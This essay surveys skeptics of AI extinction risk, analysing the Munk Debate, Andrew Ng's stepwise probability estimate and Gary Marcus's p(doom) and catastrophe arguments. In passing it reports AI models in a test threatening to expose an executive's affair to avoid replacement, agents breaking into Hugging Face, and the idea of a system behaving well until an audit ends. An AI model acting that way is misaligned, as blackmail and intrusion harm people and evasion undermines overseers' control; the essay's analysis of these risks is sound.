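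Von Wendt wrote within days of the debate, ten months before the TechRadar article, so the asteroid comparison in the lists of p(doom) estimates may well come from the debate. However, he was paraphrasing LeCun, and in his version LeCun rates the two risks as about equal, whereas in the lists he rates AI as the less likely.

### Humility and the burden of proof

In response, Tegmark asked his opponents to estimate the chance that machines would replace most human work within twenty years, and to explain how they would deal with three dangers: AI with the wrong goals, malicious people who control AI, and competition that gradually pushes humans out of every important job. He thought the stakes were so high that people who claimed AI was no threat should be the ones to supply extraordinary evidence.

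Companies can't sell a new medicine until they have shown a regulator that it is safe, and Tegmark wanted the same rule for powerful AI. Bengio cited fossil fuel companies, which had hidden the damage they were doing, as a reason for governments to step in.

The medicine example supports a rule that safety must be shown before something is allowed. A regulator that keeps an untested drug off the shelves is claiming only that nobody has yet shown it to be safe, not that it is poisonous. You can want the same rule for AI and still think the resolution is false. The audience was voting on whether the threat existed, so the burden of proof lay with Bengio and Tegmark, as it would with anyone who says something is dangerous.

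LeCun said that nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, but that the risk was negligible. The debaters also argued over a teapot that might be orbiting between Jupiter and Saturn, a version of Bertrand Russell's illustration of a claim that can't be refuted. The reply was that there is no evidence for the teapot, but plenty that AI has been improving. That difference is enough to distinguish an AI catastrophe from the teapot, but not to show how much more likely the catastrophe is.

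Bengio's humility was more persuasive than Tegmark's because recent systems had changed his mind, after a career spent expecting human-level AI to be far away. He told Griffiths that he didn't know whether the missing pieces would take a few years or decades, and asked, "can we take a chance?" Tegmark used humility more tactically. In his closing statement, he appealed for it as a scientific virtue, recalled how confidently scientists had been wrong in both directions, and told the audience that they didn't need to be certain to vote for the resolution, only to think the chance was above zero.

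### How "poses" let both sides win

At another point Tegmark described his side as "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent". Under Cromwell's rule, nothing that is logically possible should be given a probability of zero, so that standard would make even gardening an existential threat and would have given Tegmark's side the win before anyone spoke.

LeCun and Mitchell took "threat" to mean a risk large enough to matter. If a friend says the dog next door poses a threat, you assume it might plausibly bite someone, and you'd feel misled if the friend then explained that no dog's chance of biting is exactly zero. This reading is closer to ordinary usage, but it needs a threshold, and neither of them gave one.

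Even if all four debaters had agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, they would still have voted on opposite sides. Tegmark could have claimed victory because 0.1% is more than zero, and LeCun because 99.9% is close to certain safety.

The verb "poses" is vague in other ways too. It is in the present tense, and Mitchell kept returning to what AI could do now. Byrnes answers that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat today. The verb also leaves open whether to count the precautions people will take, and LeCun's whole case depended on the answer. Mitchell added that if terrorists used AI to attack humanity, the threat would be the terrorists rather than AI research.

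The few numbers in circulation were also mixed up. Von Wendt's table of the debaters' positions originally listed Bengio as giving a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most of the researchers had little or no background in AI safety.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

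Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as disinformation and bias. She accused Hinton of playing down these harms and emphasizing the risk of machines taking over. She also worried that frightened governments would restrict a technology that could help science, medicine and education, and compared such restrictions to calls to halt vaccines because of unfounded fears.

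Others still make the argument. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says that society can talk about far-fetched things from time to time, but that it is "very, very harmful" when extinction becomes the dominant subject.

Byrnes replies that by this logic any problem distracts from the others, as climate change does from obesity and obesity from attacks on democracy. He adds that AI's present and future problems overlap, since both come from huge models whose inner workings nobody properly understands. But his main objection is that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, because calling extinction risk a distraction only makes sense to someone who already thinks the risk is very small. Byrnes believes that AI has a better than 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years. If he's right, the subject deserves attention even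 at the expense of other serious problems, whereas a "1-in-a-gazillion" chance wouldn't deserve a minute of anyone's time.

I think that's mostly right, though Mitchell has a way out.

Attention is limited, so if worrying about extinction does nothing to prevent it, addressing disinformation could be a better use of time even if the risk of extinction is 1%. But Mitchell would then have to argue that the worry is useless, and she would still need at least a rough estimate of the risk to weigh against present harms.

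Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, have since tested whether the distraction happens. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people and published the results in 2025. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which they cared about more. The experiments measured public opinion after a few headlines, so Mitchell could still be right about legislators, who have limited time to write laws.

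### Who argued better?

The voting system failed during the second vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called it a draw, and promised to email everybody a ballot. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% to 39%, but the organizers' final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point swing. Rounding could explain the difference, since 67.4% and 63.6% round to 67% and 64% but are nearly four points apart.

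A Munk Debates notice reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The tally can't establish that because it shows only net movement. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the majority would have fallen from 67% to 63.6% because the larger side had more people to lose, even if neither side had argued better. It is also not known how many people filled in the emailed ballot.

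Von Wendt nevertheless thought his side had done poorly. He considered Mitchell dismissive, but suspected her flat rejection had made LeCun look like a reasonable moderate. Some of his readers disagreed about Mitchell. One thought she had come across as confident, which most audiences like, and that her point about science fiction distracting from real harm sounded like common sense.

Other listeners thought the skeptics had the better arguments. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster strongly agreed with Mitchell that the superintelligence scenarios were speculation. They faulted Tegmark for never describing a credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction, and Bengio for assuming that machines would develop a desire to preserve themselves. They also found LeCun too general. Overall, they complained that the speakers had discussed possibilities rather than probabilities.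 Byrnes made a similar criticism from the other side.

A commenter under von Wendt's post also thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, and regretted that the organizers had invited Tegmark. The commenter already knew and agreed with everything the skeptics said, and left the debate a little closer to Bengio's view.

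## Andrew Ng: a danger that cannot be disproved

LeCun said in Toronto that nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, then went on to other arguments. Later that year Andrew Ng made the same point central to his case. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, and teaches at Stanford University. He has argued against fear of AI since at least 2015, though his first argument was about timing.

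### Overpopulation on Mars

In a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, which now appears as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may overcrowd Mars one day, but nobody can do anything useful about it yet. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference the next year, he accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about being killed by them. He didn't object to a committee studying the problem, "but I don't want to be on it".

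In those years Ng readily granted that AI might become dangerous. But he was talking about when the danger might come, not how likely it was, and someone can believe that superhuman AI is five hundred years away and almost certain to kill us when it arrives. Stuart Russell objected to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars in *Human Compatible* (2019), because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

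The timing argument has also weakened. QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Ng expected human-level AI to be decades away. He hasn't strictly contradicted himself, since human-level AI needn't be evil, but many people alive today will still be alive in a few decades.

### Asking for an explanation

A week after the *Statement on AI Risk* came out in 2023, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his company's newsletter The Batch, that he struggled to see "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the statement, so he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He asked readers whom he should talk to about the other side's view and promised to report back. He made the same appeal on Twitter, and Fox Business covered it in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*.

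Hinton was one of those who talked to Ng. According to Analytics India Magazine, the two discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change. Ng has written that language models understand the world to some extent, a view he shares with Hinton, so his reasons for being calm must differ from Mitchell's.

At Halloween, Ng wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that the people he'd consulted worried about things like a malicious person using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI driving humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He said he couldn't prove that it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and wipe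 us out.

Ng's statement that he can't prove AI won't cause extinction contains no probability, so it isn't a concession. Before the draw, nobody can prove that a Powerball ticket won't win the jackpot, or that the next roll of a die won't be a six. Yet the six is nearly fifty million times as likely, with a chance of one in six compared with one in 292 million. A proponent who cites Ng's statement has learned only that Ng follows Cromwell's rule, the principle of not assigning zero probability to anything logically possible.

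The line under the letter's headline, "AI isn't likely to cause human extinction", sounds like a bigger admission than anything Ng wrote in the letter, because it would be true even if the chance were 20%.

### Are the aliens a fair comparison?

Ng's objection works against anyone whose argument stops at "it could happen". If bare possibility were a reason to act, we would have to stop broadcasting in case hostile aliens hear us, and also broadcast louder in case kind ones would come and cure cancer. Such possibilities are endless, and many call for opposite actions. Adding that the stakes are enormous doesn't help, since anyone can invent enormous stakes, which is the problem behind the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

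Like the orbiting teapot in the Munk Debate, the aliens stop being a fair comparison if there is specific evidence for one danger and none for the other. Nobody has ever detected an alien. AI systems exist, and some of the richest companies in the world are trying to make them smarter than people. (Even the aliens get a little precaution. In 2015 a group that included several scientists and Elon Musk asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone deliberately beams powerful messages at other stars.)

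The evidence offered to Ng in 2023 was not very good. On Democracy Now! that June, Bengio and Tegmark started from the point that the brain is a complicated machine, so nothing in principle stops people from building a smarter one. That supports the possibility of superhuman AI, but much more argument is needed to conclude that everyone would die. Ng did have something more specific than "it could happen", because Bengio had also published an account, summarized in The Batch, of how someone might build a rogue AI that pursues its own goals and how it might do catastrophic harm.

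Proponents also have a general answer to the charge of vagueness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, often points out that an amateur playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a decent reply to people who ask exactly how a hostile superintelligence would kill us, but it doesn't explain why the AI would be hostile. A chess program tries to beat its opponent from the first move, and Ng doubts that an AI would be set against us in that way.

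Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* describes an experiment Ng ran in 2023. He gave ChatGPT a function that would supposedly trigger a global nuclear war and tried to get it to kill everyone. He also told it to reduce carbon emissions, adding that humans were the biggest cause of them. ChatGPT suggested a PR campaign to raise awareness of climate change. Ng concluded that current models obey the law and avoid harm by default.

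Ng was testing whether a chatbot would do something terrible when told to. Proponents worry more about what a system will do when people get in the way of its goals. In June 2025, Anthropic gave sixteen leading models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it hadn't seen such behavior in ordinary use. That October, Bengio warned about machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

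In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ng told The Economist's podcast that the break-in was an engineering problem to solve and no sign of imminent catastrophe, according to RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026). He compared AI to commercial aviation and said it gets safer with every problem people find.

None of this is evidence that AI will kill everyone, and blackmail in a made-up office is far less serious than extinction. But nobody has comparable findings about aliens, so Ng can no longer treat the two dangers as equally speculative. He can still say that nobody has shown the later steps to be likely.

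### One in ten million

In December 2023 Ng had tried to estimate those steps himself. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he repeated the radio-wave comparison and said that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He still described a hypothetical one, in which an AI asked to cut carbon emissions decides to remove the humans, other AI systems fail to stop it, and the first AI obtains something like nuclear weapons. He gave each step a probability for the next hundred years and multiplied them.

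The right-hand column below shows how the same sum might look to someone more worried. Those numbers are invented.

| Step | Ng | A more worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| A top AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading AI systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | under 1% | 50% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | under 1% | 10% |
| All three | under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

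Ng worked out that a danger of this size would be expected to finish us off about once in a billion years.

Ng's estimate is a concession. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. His estimate is also far more usable than anything on record from LeCun or Mitchell, because he specified extinction, a hundred years, and a particular route. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported that Ng had put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in ten million, but did not mention that the calculation was hypothetical or covered only an AI takeover.

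The weak point is the multiplication. It's valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

risk = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*)

If one of the world's best AI systems has gone rogue, its rivals are more likely than usual to have the same fault or fail to recognize it, because they probably learned from similar data by similar methods. An AI that has slipped past every other leading system is also presumably very capable, which makes the third step more likely too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small warning because they worked together. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* called them an army. But they all came from one company, and Ng was counting on systems from other companies to object.

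Ng's figure also requires near certainty about the steps. Someone who gives the right-hand column just a 1% chance of being correct should put the risk at one in 20,000 or higher, at least 500 times his figure.

Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Ng argued that other people's estimates are so much larger because people who are asked about a disaster picture it vividly and then overestimate its probability. This may well be part of the reason, and even Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses. But any event, including one that has happened, looks unlikely when it is broken into enough steps. Ten steps with even odds have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand.

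Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to write out realistic AI disaster scenarios and estimate the odds of each. This was much more than he wanted in 2016, and most proponents would support it. By October 2026, according to RT, he thought efforts to prevent an existential danger from AI were unnecessary.

### The harm of being afraid

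If the risk is one in ten million, the fear might easily do more harm than the danger. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths in a century, so a rule that delayed one good medicine could cause more deaths than it prevented. At one in a thousand, the expected toll is eight million. So Ng's complaint, like Mitchell's about distraction, depends on a low estimate of the risk.

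His first example, in the Halloween letter, was high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company backed by his investment firm. He wrote that they were apprehensive about AI because they'd heard it might cause human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He asked in the letter whether this was scaring young people away from good careers, and later wrote to the Senate that it was. He didn't say how many students in either place, so he hasn't measured this harm, although it could be measured in principle.

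LeCun and Jordan have since made similar complaints, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Ng's second example, open-source software, is more serious. Open-source AI is free for anyone to download and modify. If governments required a license for every large model, a rich company could hire lawyers to get one, but a few volunteers probably couldn't. Ng told the senators that regulating large models made no more sense than regulating high-horsepower motors. A motor can power a blender or a weapons lab, so he would regulate the medical devices and weapons people build with it. Proponents of regulation reply that a motor can't pick its own use, and that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

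Ng suspects that some of the fear is deliberate. He argued that large AI companies would rather not compete with free software, and that nonprofits can raise money to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured". In a later letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he added that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. After SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) and other outlets covered Ng's views, Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which suggests that he was not trying to protect Google's market share. When Ng told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the industry was again stoking fears for publicity and to shape regulation, Constantin replied that her outlet's reporting had found people imitating one another but no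 coordination. Ng accepts that many worried people are sincere. He also has interests of his own, including a seat on Amazon's board.

He made the best case for his view of the harm in March 2026, in the letter that opens The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. He wrote that exaggerated fear of nuclear power kept reactors from being built and led to millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. If AI could save lives on that scale, needless delay would be a disaster too. But in the same letter he cited a British study of anti-AI messages in which the claim that AI will cause extinction had largely failed to alarm people, so at that point it can't have been causing much of the harm. And people can call the fear of nuclear power excessive because reactors have run for decades and researchers have compared the deaths they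 cause with the deaths from coal, a comparison nobody can yet make for superhuman AI.

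## Gary Marcus: extinction unlikely, catastrophe more likely

Gary Marcus, like Ng, thinks extinction is unlikely. But while Ng dislikes regulating AI models, Marcus has spent years asking governments to regulate AI much more strictly. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He is known as a skeptic mostly because he argues that large language models are unreliable and won't lead to human-level intelligence.

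That doubt is about today's technology, and someone who holds it can still be quite worried about what comes next. The Good Fight, a podcast by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, introduced Marcus as someone who thinks the industry is on the wrong path to superintelligence but still believes that superior AI may one day seriously threaten humanity.

### Neither 0% nor 100%

In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus wrote that he didn't think there was a 100% chance of humans going extinct any time soon, "nor a 0% chance either". By p(doom) he meant the chance that everyone dies, "say in the next hundred years", so his definition leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control of the world.

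Ruling out 0% and 100% only follows Cromwell's rule, but Marcus also explained why he leaned towards the low end. He couldn't construct a scenario of full extinction that he took seriously. He argued that people are resourceful and live all over the planet, so killing everyone would require reaching "every nook and cranny on earth", which would be hard even for someone trying to do it. He wrote that Covid was terrible but killed about one person in a thousand.

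He then warned readers not to put much weight on this, because his failure to think of a convincing scenario from his couch didn't mean that there wasn't one. Some people once couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight, others nuclear weapons, and in the Reagan years Marcus himself hadn't imagined that a game show host could become president. He could already faintly imagine one route to extinction, in which somebody uses AI to create new toxins and it goes wrong.

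Marcus's examples are a little selective, because people remember the failures of imagination that came before real events but have no record of the countless disasters that nobody imagined and that never happened. His modest conclusion still holds. If you can't think of a way for something to happen, that is some evidence against it, but the evidence gets weaker the further ahead you look. Marcus was looking up to a century ahead, and he pointed out that in 1990 hardly anybody foresaw social networks with a billion users.

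In 2023 Marcus conceded that the probability of extinction might not be zero, and he was less sure than Ng or LeCun that it was very low. He saw "no solid argument that the number is zero", or even that it was infinitesimal, and he couldn't understand why so many of his colleagues ridiculed the subject.

### A separate number for catastrophe

Marcus thought the argument over extinction obscured a more useful question. He proposed a second quantity, p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills, say, 1% of the population or more. He gave no figure for it but thought it was much higher than p(doom).

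One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, ten times the toll of Covid by Marcus's own estimate. The Second World War would count as a catastrophe by this definition, and the 1918 flu pandemic probably would too. The concept has an advantage over extinction because there is some history to reason from. Nobody has observed a human extinction, but disasters of this size have happened twice in little more than a century, though AI caused neither.

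In his main example, criminals bet that the American stock market will fall, then use AI to knock out the country's power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into a physical war. In a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP, which Briefly published as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he told a similar story that ended in nuclear war "or something like that". Then he added, "Extinction? I don't know."

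This scenario doesn't require a superintelligent machine, or one with goals of its own, which makes it easier to believe than most stories about rogue AI. But it still depends on several steps, including an enormous war, because a blackout alone wouldn't come close to killing 80 million people. AI also plays a fairly small part in it. A government that wanted to prevent this particular disaster might do more by protecting the grid and keeping a working hotline to Moscow than by regulating chatbots.

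Marcus's general point doesn't depend on the example. He distinguished two conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(doom | superintelligence) and P(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption)

The risk of extinction depends on the arrival of superintelligence, which Marcus thought was nowhere near. The risk of catastrophe hardly depends on it, because people are already adopting AI widely. He was therefore more worried about the "overapplication of mediocre AI", such as language models that run military strategy or make hiring decisions affecting millions, than about a machine smart enough to catch its own mistakes.

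Marcus didn't keep strictly to his definition. Near the end of the essay, he described a world in which rich children have human tutors and poor children get cheap AI tutors that make things up, and remarked that "you can have catastrophe without mass death". That may be true, but such a world wouldn't count under a definition based on the number of dead.

Neither of Marcus's two quantities includes a permanent AI takeover in which nobody died, though that would be an existential catastrophe. His best argument against extinction, that humans live everywhere and are hard to kill, doesn't make such a takeover any less likely.

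### From "vanishingly unlikely" to 3%

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and volunteers for PauseAI. In the episode description for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (Doom Debates, 2025), Shapira presents it as a debate about whether p(doom) is about 50% "or if it's less than 1%". The "less than 1%" is Shapira's wording rather than an estimate from Marcus, whose written account of the debate contains no percentage. Marcus recalled telling Shapira that the chance of extinction was low, and wrote that at the time catastrophe had seemed likely to him and outright doom "vanishingly unlikely".

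That account comes from *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, which Marcus published two months after the debate. Besides relying on human resilience, he had previously thought that AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He had also thought that people who used it maliciously, for instance to brew biological weapons at home, might do a lot of damage but that others would eventually stop them. He then revised his estimate to "maybe 3%", which he said was much higher than a month earlier.

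The reason was Elon Musk, whose company xAI unveiled its model Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. At the event, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Grok was meanwhile producing antisemitic and sexually violent text. xAI said that a few small changes to the system had caused an episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Marcus inferred from this that the company was trying to control its AI by trial and error. An Anthropic employee had also criticized xAI for releasing the model without the usual safety testing.

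Marcus's list of what it might take to wreck the planet included a very powerful person with devoted followers, leverage over governments and a taste for risk, and poor control over an AI that didn't have to be especially smart. He thought Musk now fitted the description. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and almost no regulation would stop him from putting Grok in charge of them.

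By Bayes' theorem, the events of that week justify moving from 1% to 3% only if they were about three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a world that isn't. A reasonable person could think they were. But if "vanishingly unlikely" had meant something like one in ten thousand, the events would have to be about 300 times as likely, and a badly behaved chatbot and an alarming remark from its owner aren't nearly such strong evidence. So either Marcus's earlier estimate wasn't as low as it sounded, or he overreacted.

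The 3% also has no date and may cover some disasters that people would survive. Marcus had thought extinction unlikely mainly because it would be hard to kill people in every nook and cranny. Everything that alarmed him concerned how a disaster might start, and none of it made killing everyone easier. He repeated in the same post that humans are resourceful and widely spread. He also put the chance of Musk having a billion robots within the decade near zero, and not much higher for the decade after. The post begins with literal extinction but ends with a real risk of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used in the Senate.

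Marcus noted that his figure was still lower than those of most people in the industry. This is probably true, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared Hinton's 10% to 20%, which it described as a chance of extinction, with Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Taken at face value, 3% is at least 300,000 times Ng's estimate for the route to extinction he considered. A 3% chance of everyone dying is hard to call negligible, and Marcus didn't call it that. By then he was skeptical of language models and of the people predicting doom, but he didn't really doubt that the danger deserved action.

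### By 2030

Marcus isn't known to have changed the figure since, though he has become much harsher about people who give higher ones. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus then published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* on September 10, 2026. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon was right to accuse the leading companies of hubris. He also said AI was already doing harm and many of its risks were real, but he called the constant focus on the end of the world "absurd".

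Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, though he expects superintelligence eventually. He argued that even if machines had both the motive and the intelligence, and nobody could shut them down, proponents would still have to explain how the machines would kill every last person. He had never seen a proponent do this with any sophistication. The best attempt he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He considered it entertaining science fiction and a useful call to take AI risk seriously, but weak on this point. He added that people who imagine a war between humans and machines don't seem to know anything about how wars work.

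This sounds like the argument from poor imagination that Marcus had warned against in 2023, but the deadline makes it stronger. A failure to imagine how technology could kill everyone in fifty or a hundred years is weak evidence, because nobody knows what technology there will be. By September 2026, the end of 2030 was little more than four years away. To kill everyone by then, an AI would have to work with roughly today's factories, armies and laboratories, or change them extraordinarily fast. Some proponents do expect AI to speed up research that much, so they won't accept the premise. Still, Marcus's argument is consistent with his 2023 warning and with his 3% estimate, which had no deadline.

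Marcus's most serious accusation was that a decade of talk about doom had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. He estimated that people worried about doom had themselves received close to a billion dollars in funding, perhaps more, and said that none of the safety work they had sponsored had produced a working solution to the core problem. He thought that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might turn out to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

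Fear of dangerous AI helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, which they presented as a safer alternative to leaving AI with Google, and several OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety. It's much less clear that fear attracts investors. Warnings and investment have both grown since 2023, but so have sales, and a company with fast-growing sales can raise money without warning of catastrophe. Axios reported that many people took one Anthropic employee's warning that September for either a gaffe or marketing ahead of the company's stock market launch. The launch in November broke records, which would be unsurprising whether the warning had impressed investors or they had ignored it.

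LeCun and Ng also complain that predictions of doom do harm, but unlike Marcus's complaint, theirs depends on the predictions being wrong. If warnings draw money into AI, they do more harm if the technology really might kill everyone than if it is safe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% should therefore be more troubled by Marcus's accusation than Marcus is.

### Regulation without a high estimate

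Marcus was calling for regulation before he had published any estimate. In March 2023 he, Musk and more than a thousand others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. In a TED talk that April, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, he proposed a global nonprofit to regulate AI, mainly because unreliable systems were becoming what he called misinformation machines. In May he sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing and argued for a national or international AI agency, according to Terra Daily's version of the AFP interview.

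Marcus didn't sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, which was released two weeks after the hearing. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he was unimpressed that some signatories were building the systems they warned about. If they believed their own warning, he asked, "why are you working on this at all?"

By July 2025 Marcus was asking for legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties, because voluntary agreements between companies were "not going to cut it". In October 2026 he said AI would cost lives, and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

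You can accept nearly all of this and still think the chance of extinction is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and the chance of extinction at 0.01%. The smallest disaster that meets Marcus's definition of catastrophe would kill 80 million people.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
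| Catastrophe, at its smallest | 10% | 80 million | 8 million |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |

The catastrophe accounts for most of the expected deaths, so removing the second row barely changes the case for regulation. Disinformation, fraud and bias strengthen that case, though they cause no deaths. It's therefore a mistake to treat a low p(doom) as an argument against regulating AI in general. Ng needs further premises to reach that conclusion, such as that the smaller harms are manageable and that rules for models would do more harm than good.

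At Marcus's own estimate of "maybe 3%", extinction has an expected toll of 240 million deaths, more than a minimal catastrophe would kill even if it were certain. This doesn't prove that he should worry about extinction first, because catastrophes can be far bigger than the minimum and his estimate is a loose guess. But since July 2025 he can no longer justify putting extinction second just by saying that it's less likely.

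In the 2023 essay, Marcus also complained that people who want to wait for better numbers confuse how well we can estimate a danger with how likely it is. "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us," he wrote. Nobody can say precisely how likely synthetic biology is to cause a catastrophe, yet hardly anyone concludes that laboratories should take no precautions. Marcus concluded that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction", and cited the people who had ridiculed early climate warnings and turned out to be wrong.

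The history is more mixed than that. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and those who doubted him were right. Imprecision also can't be a reason to act by itself, because then we would have to act on Ng's aliens too.

His principle is also more useful for justifying action than for deciding which action to take. He quoted Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, who said that people will accept larger sacrifices if their p(doom) is higher. Marcus agreed that this made a rough number worth having. He wrote that the probabilities weren't high enough to warrant bombing data centers "any time soon", a reference to Yudkowsky's argument that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. So his opposition to the most extreme measures depends on his estimate of extinction,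 unlike his support for audits and an agency.

### An awkward ally

Proponents have reason to like Marcus. He thinks language models are overrated but still says the companies need strict regulation, so he can't easily be accused of believing the hype. When Shapira introduced himself to the writer Claire Berlinski's audience, he named Marcus and Yudkowsky as examples of the "top names" who had come on his show.

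Others cite Marcus as proof that doubters worry too. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall quoted another of Marcus's posts on Coxon and summed up its message as "not implausible and not something to laugh off". But Marcus thought that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. He called Coxon's firsthand view of the dangerous thinking inside two companies plausible, not extinction. Marshall isn't a proponent himself, and he regards percentages for human extinction as "bullshitting and spitballing".

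The alliance is fairly solid on policy. In a 2025 conversation with Liam Robins, a student who had put his p(doom) at 3.38%, Shapira discussed measures that make sense whatever one's p(doom). Audits and liability are likely candidates, since people worried about fraud and people worried about extinction could both support them.

Proponents can still object that rules written for misuse and error may do little about loss of control. Liability makes companies pay after the harm, which is no help if no one survives to sue. An audit finds the faults a system shows during the audit, and a system trying to escape control might behave well until it ended. An agency that spends its time on disinformation might have no power to stop a dangerous training run. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes measures closer to what a proponent would want. Proposals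 in California that November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. A revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own, more powerful successors.

Marcus isn't known to have answered this objection directly, but his writing contains parts of an answer. In 2023 he said that uncontrollable superintelligence might not be the most important risk for policy, because it was a long way off and its probability was "lowish (?)" (the question mark is his). He added that a superintelligence people could control would also be dangerous, depending on who controlled it. Measures that only keep humans in control wouldn't do much to reduce that danger.

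He doesn't think the technical problem is solved, either. He has said he would like to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, if he had the funding. He thinks it is hopeless to align a system through its training data alone, and that AI will need to represent moral principles and reason about them. Like LeCun, he hopes for a different kind of AI, but he doesn't assume companies will build it.

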